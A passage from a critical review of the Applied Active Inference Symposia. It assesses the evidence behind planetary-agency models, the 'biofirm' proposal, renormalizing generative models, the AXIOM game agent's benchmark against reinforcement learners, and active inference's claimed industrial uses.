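That standard is fair, but someone still has to meet it. Treating a person as one agent is useful because you can predict that a thirsty person will get a drink, which you could hardly do by modeling each of their microbes. Treating a group as one agent needs to help with prediction in the same way. Ann and Ben each want to win, but together they always break even, so the pair can't prefer winning. Anyone who calls the pair an agent would have to say what it does prefer, and then use that to predict something about the game that you couldn't predict from separate models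 of Ann and Ben.

Of the three 2023 sessions, only Isomura's relied on a prediction that had already held up when tested on new data. A similar test could have contradicted Boiten's proposed model, but not the Gaia talk's account of human behaviour.

A later Gaia study gets closer to a test. *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale* (Rubin, Heins and colleagues, 2026) simulated the climate 100 times, for 200,000 years each. Heins was an announced speaker in 2023, and Friston is a co-author. In the model, the biomass on Earth is the inside and incoming sunlight is the outside. Temperature acts as the planet's sense, and carbon dioxide as its means of action. Biomass alone was enough to estimate the sunlight fairly well, even through sudden changes. The estimate failed in both controls, one that held the biomass constant and one that cut its influence on carbon dioxide.

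The first control was bound to fail, since a constant can't track anything. The second is more informative because it shows that the tracking depends on life's effect on the carbon cycle. But the mercury in a thermometer also tracks the outside temperature, and few people would call a thermometer an agent. The study also ran entirely in a model built so that biomass affects the climate, so it can't show that the real Earth behaves this way.

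### Power and ignorance

On 13 November 2024, Albarracin and the philosopher Sonia de Jager presented their work together, as a conversation that applied the terms of active inference to society. In active inference, a "policy" is a possible course of action. Albarracin proposed that people gain power in two ways, by associating with others who have desirable policies and by becoming better at taking in and processing information. One could test this by measuring people's connections and access to information first and their influence later. Measuring them all at once wouldn't be enough, because powerful people also attract allies and can pay for better information.

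According to the session summary, de Jager's *Active ignorance* (2024) proposes to revise the image of the mind that active inference inherited from Immanuel Kant, using philosophers who came after him. A related idea, the "negintelligible", describes how a mind works against itself when it faces problems that are incomplete or too hard to solve. Similarly, in the mathematics, an agent's choice of approximate belief determines what it will fail to notice. De Jager's contribution was philosophical and made no prediction.

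### Bioregions and biofirms

Bioregionalism is the idea that people should organize culture and the economy around watersheds and the areas that supply their food. According to The BioFi Project's *Becoming Inhabitants* (2026), the first continental bioregional congress met in North America in 1984. A bioregional model is meant to show people in such an area how its water, soil, species and economy affect each other, and what might happen if they changed something. One project, which the Buckminster Fuller Institute (BFI) co-leads, aims to build scenarios quickly at every scale from a watershed to the biosphere, and to connect them to an inventory of solutions and investors. A partner company, Digital Gaia, is applying active inference.

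At the 2024 symposium, John Clippinger of the group First Principles First and Andrew Pashea of the Institute proposed a "biofirm" to look after such a region. The Active Inference Institute (2025) archived several presentations on it from across the three days. *Econet action plan* (Kulikauskas, 2024) is an attendee's account of the roundtable that Clippinger organized. The biofirm would observe its region through sensors and reports from people, and groups of software agents would represent the region and its inhabitants in the digital world. Clippinger said the work rests on homeostasis (keeping several things in balance) rather than extraction. He also thought the models could be simple and need little computing power.

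A biofirm would prefer to keep each quantity within a range, whereas an ordinary firm prefers more profit to less, without limit. For example, an agent responsible for soil moisture might have preferences that assign a probability of 0.8 to "in range" and 0.1 each to "too dry" and "too wet". If it does nothing, it expects a 40% chance that the soil will stay in range and a 60% chance that it will be too dry. If it irrigates, the chance of staying in range rises to 70%, but the soil may end up too wet. The preference value is 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.6 ln 0.1 = −1.47 for doing nothing and 0.7 ln 0.8 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.85 for irrigating. The agent therefore irrigates, unless it expects to gain at least 0.62 nats more information by doing nothing.

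The presenters had software, the Active Inference Institute's *Biofirm* code, which simulates an ecosystem in which each agent controls one variable, and compares the outcome with random control at different levels of noise. Another part of the code uses the AI search service Perplexity to research California's counties and draft business pitches for them. The code's description includes no results and no mention of a trial in a real region.

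Random control is also a very weak baseline, since a controller as simple as a thermostat would beat it. A more informative comparison would be a simple rule such as "irrigate when the soil is dry". Active inference should have an advantage where readings are unreliable or agents have conflicting goals, for example when one agent has to water the soil from a river that another is trying to keep full.

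The larger gap is that a simulated agent adjusts its variable directly, while a real biofirm would have to pay, persuade or advise people who have their own preferences. It couldn't order a farmer to irrigate, for example. The organizers were aware of at least part of this problem. *Biofirm*, a set of working notes, calls for the firm to include local people's views and deliberations, and mentions a tension between investors who want a return and local communities.

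Clippinger raised "bioregional financing" at the roundtable, but another participant, Matthew Moroney, asked what they could implement immediately. Kulikauskas felt that nobody had a good answer, and afterwards drafted a 500,000-euro plan for volunteers in 100 bioregions to keep miniature ecosystems on their tables. The Active Inference Institute (2024) had opened the biofirm code repository two weeks before the symposium. As of the following September, nobody had changed the code since March.

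## AI agents and industry: from the 2024 keynote to 2026

Friston's keynote at the 2024 symposium, "From pixels to planning: scale-free active inference", was about applying active inference to larger problems. A standard discrete active inference agent keeps tables of its hidden states and the transitions between them. That works for a task with two cues and a prize, but a video has far too many states. In the paper behind the talk, *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) conceded that most applications of active inference had been small for this reason.

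Their answer is the renormalizing generative model, in which each level summarizes patterns over larger areas and longer times than the level below. The name comes from physics, where renormalization means replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that keeps the properties of interest.

### From pixels to events

The procedure first cuts an image into small patches. For each patch position, it finds a few basic patterns that can be mixed in different amounts to reproduce what tends to appear there. It then rounds the amounts to a handful of values, so each patch becomes a short list of discrete numbers.

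Next it groups neighbouring patches in fours and numbers each distinct combination it has seen. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, give an example with a group of two. If the pair's values are (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) at four successive moments, its states are numbered 1, 2, 2 and 3. The next level groups and numbers these states in the same way, and this repeats until one group covers the whole image. Every group has a single parent, so the model only needs small tables that link each parent to its own children.

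No level can have more states than there were training images, which limits the number of combinations at the higher levels. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the team built the structure from 13 examples of each digit, which gave 130 states at the level of the whole image. They then showed the model 10,000 training images once each. It learned from only about a fifth of them, skipping those that would not have made its tables more informative.

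The model classified 95.1% of new images correctly. Neural networks had passed 99% on this dataset by the late 1990s, though with six times as many training images. Friston and colleagues also report 99.8% accuracy on the half of the test images to which the model assigned the highest probability, and describe this as state of the art on a "self-selected subset". Most classifiers would score higher without the half of the test images that are hardest for them, so 95.1% is the figure to compare with other methods.

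For video, the model groups moments as well as places. Each group has a state and also a path, which is the rule by which the state is currently changing. A state at one level sets the starting state and path of the groups below it, so it covers two of their steps. A state at the third level covers four steps at the bottom level, and Friston and colleagues call this state an event.

They trained one such model on two wingbeats of a digital dove, and it compressed each wingbeat into eight events. When they gave it only a quarter of the picture, it filled in the rest by the sixth frame. The model had been trained only on that dove, so this was closer to recognizing a familiar sequence from part of it than to predicting something new.

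### Planning backwards from a hit

The team demonstrated planning on a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to return a bouncing ball. They generated 21,280 frames of random play and kept 1,024 of them, in stretches that ran from one hit to the next without a miss. The model took about 18 seconds on a personal computer to compress these into 233 events. Up to three different events could follow each one, because the paddle can reach the ball in more than one way.

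The agent plans by working backwards. It marks the events that contain a hit, then the events that can lead to those, and so on. From nearly every event, a hit was at most 16 events away. The agent heavily penalizes any event from which it can't reach a hit in time, which leaves it on a path to one.

The model predicts the next frames, including where the paddle will be, and a separate step picks whichever movement makes the prediction come true. The model doesn't represent the agent's own actions. Friston and colleagues describe the agent as "unaware it is the author of its sensorium".

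The agent didn't miss a ball in 512 frames, even though the team added random slips to its movements. In a simplified Breakout, where the ball also knocks out rows of targets, they doubled the training frames to 2,048. The agent sometimes missed in this game, and could recover only once the game returned to an event it recognized.

Much of this success comes from the choice of training data. The team threw away about 95% of the random play, so the model contains almost nothing but good play. This is a legitimate use of the reward signal, but it means the agent needed 21,280 frames of experience rather than 1,024. Friston and colleagues declined to benchmark any of their examples against other learners, saying "this is not a machine learning paper". They still called it self-evident that their methods generally need less data than existing ones, which may be true.

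They were more candid about the main weakness, which is that the models are "brittle" and can't respond to unfamiliar events. They compared this to someone who can ride a bike from a standing start but has to go back to the start after a fall.

Two years later, Zaghw and colleagues, who include Friston and the biofirm's Andrew Pashea, translated the original software into Python so that others could check and reuse it. They also described where the published equations and the code differ. In the equations, a belief about one moment depends on the moments before and after it, whereas the code only predicts forward and then corrects the prediction when the next observation arrives.

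The code and the equations also treat scarce data differently. Suppose the model has one count for each of two outcomes. The code takes the logarithm of the average probability, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The equations take the average of the logarithm, −1, which is lower because the true probability might be close to zero. With 100 counts for each outcome, the two scores differ by less than 0.003. The choice therefore matters most early in learning, when these models are supposed to perform especially well.

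The Python version matched the original on every test Zaghw and colleagues ran. They point out that this shows the translation is faithful but doesn't validate the method. They listed benchmarking as a next step, so in August 2026 the models from the keynote still lacked the comparison that Friston and colleagues had declined to make in 2024.

### AXIOM against reinforcement learning

A related project did make such a comparison. *AXIOM* (2025) presents a game-playing agent from VERSES, which also employed most of the keynote paper's authors. Conor Heins worked on both papers. AXIOM divides the picture into objects instead of square blocks, so it isn't a renormalizing generative model. Like those models, though, it adds a new state when the existing ones can't explain an observation.

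AXIOM sorts pixels into objects by colour and position, and assigns each object a type so that what it learns about one ball applies to the next. It describes movement with a shared stock of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing. It predicts the next motion from the object's surroundings, the agent's action and the reward. Every 500 frames it tries merging similar entries, and keeps each merge that lowers expected free energy. For example, if the ball has hit the bottom of the screen in several places and the agent lost a point each time, AXIOM can merge these cases into a general rule about the bottom of the screen.

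The team created ten simple games with the help of a large language model and gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn each game. They compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learners known for needing little data: BBF, which has no model of the world, and DreamerV3, which learns one. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs. The last column is for a version of AXIOM that plans without considering information gain.

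| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

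AXIOM clearly beat both rivals on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Its lead over DreamerV3 on Bounce and Impact was small compared with the variation between runs. It had the lowest average on Cross and Drive, so the team slightly overstated the results in saying that it did as well or better in every game. The comparison is still much stronger evidence than a demonstration without rivals. The Hunt score of 206 against 6 is weak support for the order-of-magnitude lead that Friston expected in 2021, because a ratio means little when one score is near zero. The team also confirmed that the rivals improve with more practice on the games where they had seemed no better than random.

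The last column is awkward for active inference, because AXIOM had a higher average without information gain in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small. This version also beat both rivals in nine games. According to the team, curiosity drew the agent to situations that were informative but lost it points. The information gain term had been essential on Schneider's tilted table, but reward was extremely rare there, whereas the AXIOM team designed its games so that learning wouldn't depend on difficult exploration.

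So AXIOM's lead must come mostly from its other parts. One is merging, since AXIOM's score on Gold fell from 190 to 45 without it. Another is the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and sometimes collide. The team acknowledges that it engineered this assumption by hand. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) notes that AXIOM's assumptions fit the dynamics "found in arcade game environments", and the test consisted entirely of such games. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn to identify objects. A better test would compare AXIOM with a reinforcement learner that started with the same list of objects, and would use games that somebody else had designed. The team named Atari and Minecraft as future goals.

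AXIOM is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, while BBF takes 135. But planning adds another 252 to 534 milliseconds, and BBF doesn't plan, so BBF is faster overall.

### The 2025 symposium on industry

The fifth symposium, from 12 to 14 November 2025, had industry as its theme, and Friston was again the keynote speaker. In its call for presentations, the Active Inference Institute asked about success stories, lessons learned, remaining challenges and research that would speed up applications. Presenters could submit a recorded talk of 15 to 60 minutes or take a live slot of 30 to 90 minutes for a panel or discussion. They could also run a workshop, tutorial or hackathon of one to three hours, as long as they shared the materials openly.

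The announcement of the *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* mentioned more than 20 presenters, on subjects from urban planning to biologically plausible models of decision-making. The event ultimately had over 45 presenters and 30 hours of sessions, according to the Active Inference Institute's *November 2025 Newsletter* (2025), which called it "our best yet". The Institute had also looked for sponsors, and it thanked them in the newsletter without naming them.

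The 2025 abstract book (Safron, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) lists 39 contributors, 14 of whom had also been in the 2024 book. Several of the returning contributors work on applications, but at an early stage. Cloutier was still building a prototype Lego robot, and Pashea's biofirm was a simulation. Denise Holt, who contributed in both years, gave a talk promoting decentralized AI, in which many separately run agents cooperate instead of relying on one central system. The talk advocated a direction the industry might take and shouldn't count as evidence of a working product. Sanjeev Namjoshi, who first appeared in the abstract book in 2025, has written a textbook of active inference for engineers. It came out in 2026, and an Active Inference Institute reading group meets weekly to discuss it.

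Presenters proposed sessions by filling in a form with an abstract, due a month before the meeting. The field's academic conference, the International Workshop on Active Inference (IWAI), is more selective. Its reviewers accepted 24 full papers from 76 submissions in 2025 and 17 from 54 in 2024, a little under a third each year. VERSES's *Reflections on International Workshop on Active Inference 2025* (2025) reports that the workshop's attendance rose from 120 to 176 in a year.

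The two meetings share some people. Friston was a keynote speaker at IWAI (2025), and Inês Hipólito and Ben White, both earlier symposium speakers, were on its social science panel. Reviewers can reject full papers submitted to the workshop. The symposium's open format lets people like Cloutier show an unfinished robot year after year and get comments on it, but viewers have to judge the evidence in each talk for themselves.

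### Safety and machine consciousness

The fifth symposium's published plans included little about AI safety. The call's topics were industry, open-source tools and education. Afterwards, the Institute's summary of the sessions listed industrial uses, tools, education, games, embodiment and philosophy.

People can read AXIOM's model, which matters for safety. The team could plot where on the screen the agent expected to gain or lose points, and could see its predictions as coloured objects in particular positions. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through one game, AXIOM treated them as new types and its score dipped before recovering. The team could prevent the dip by making it identify objects by shape instead. Doing this with a large neural network would be much harder. But AXIOM is readable partly because its designers decided in advance that it would represent the world as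 objects, and nobody has shown that this works outside simple games.

Contributors to the symposium have done more work on whether AI agents could have experiences. Hongju Pae, who contributed in 2025 and became a research fellow of the Institute that autumn, is looking for measurable signs of subjective experience in artificial agents, in a project that also covers what Pae calls "developmental alignment". By June 2026, Pae had raised $20,000 through crowdfunding and completed five papers, two of which had been accepted. One of them, for a symposium on machine consciousness, is about the minimum an artificial agent would need to have a subjective perspective. The Pong agent, which doesn't represent its own actions, gives some idea of what an active inference agent can do without much of a self.

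Work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, was at the planning stage. The Active Inference Institute's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced Mahault Albarracin, a speaker in 2023 and 2024, as a new fellow. Albarracin's project is to set up an "Active Inference Alignment Coalition" of several universities.

### Evidence of industrial use

The most prominent industrial example in the Institute's 2026 news came from the self-driving car company Waymo, whose researchers published *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* in *Nature Communications*. Friston praised the paper on Waymo's blog as an application to real-world problems.

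The paper describes a large company, Waymo, using active inference to model human drivers. A company that tests self-driving cars needs to know what a human driver would do when another car pulls out, for instance to judge whether its own car did better. The paper isn't evidence that Waymo uses active inference to steer its cars.

Some insiders are also cautious. Maxwell Ramstead, who contributed to the 2025 abstract book, has said that the free energy principle has yet to live up to the hype in some respects. The 2025 call asked for success stories, but a model of human drivers is a narrower success than industry-wide adoption.

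The theme of the 2026 IWAI workshop in Madrid was "foundations", although it still invited papers on robotics and industrial problems. The Active Inference Institute's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) gave the dates of the sixth symposium as 12 to 14 November, but a month later the Institute shortened it to 12 and 13 November. The Institute planned a free online meeting, perhaps with some in-person events around the world, and in June it was inviting presenters and sponsors.
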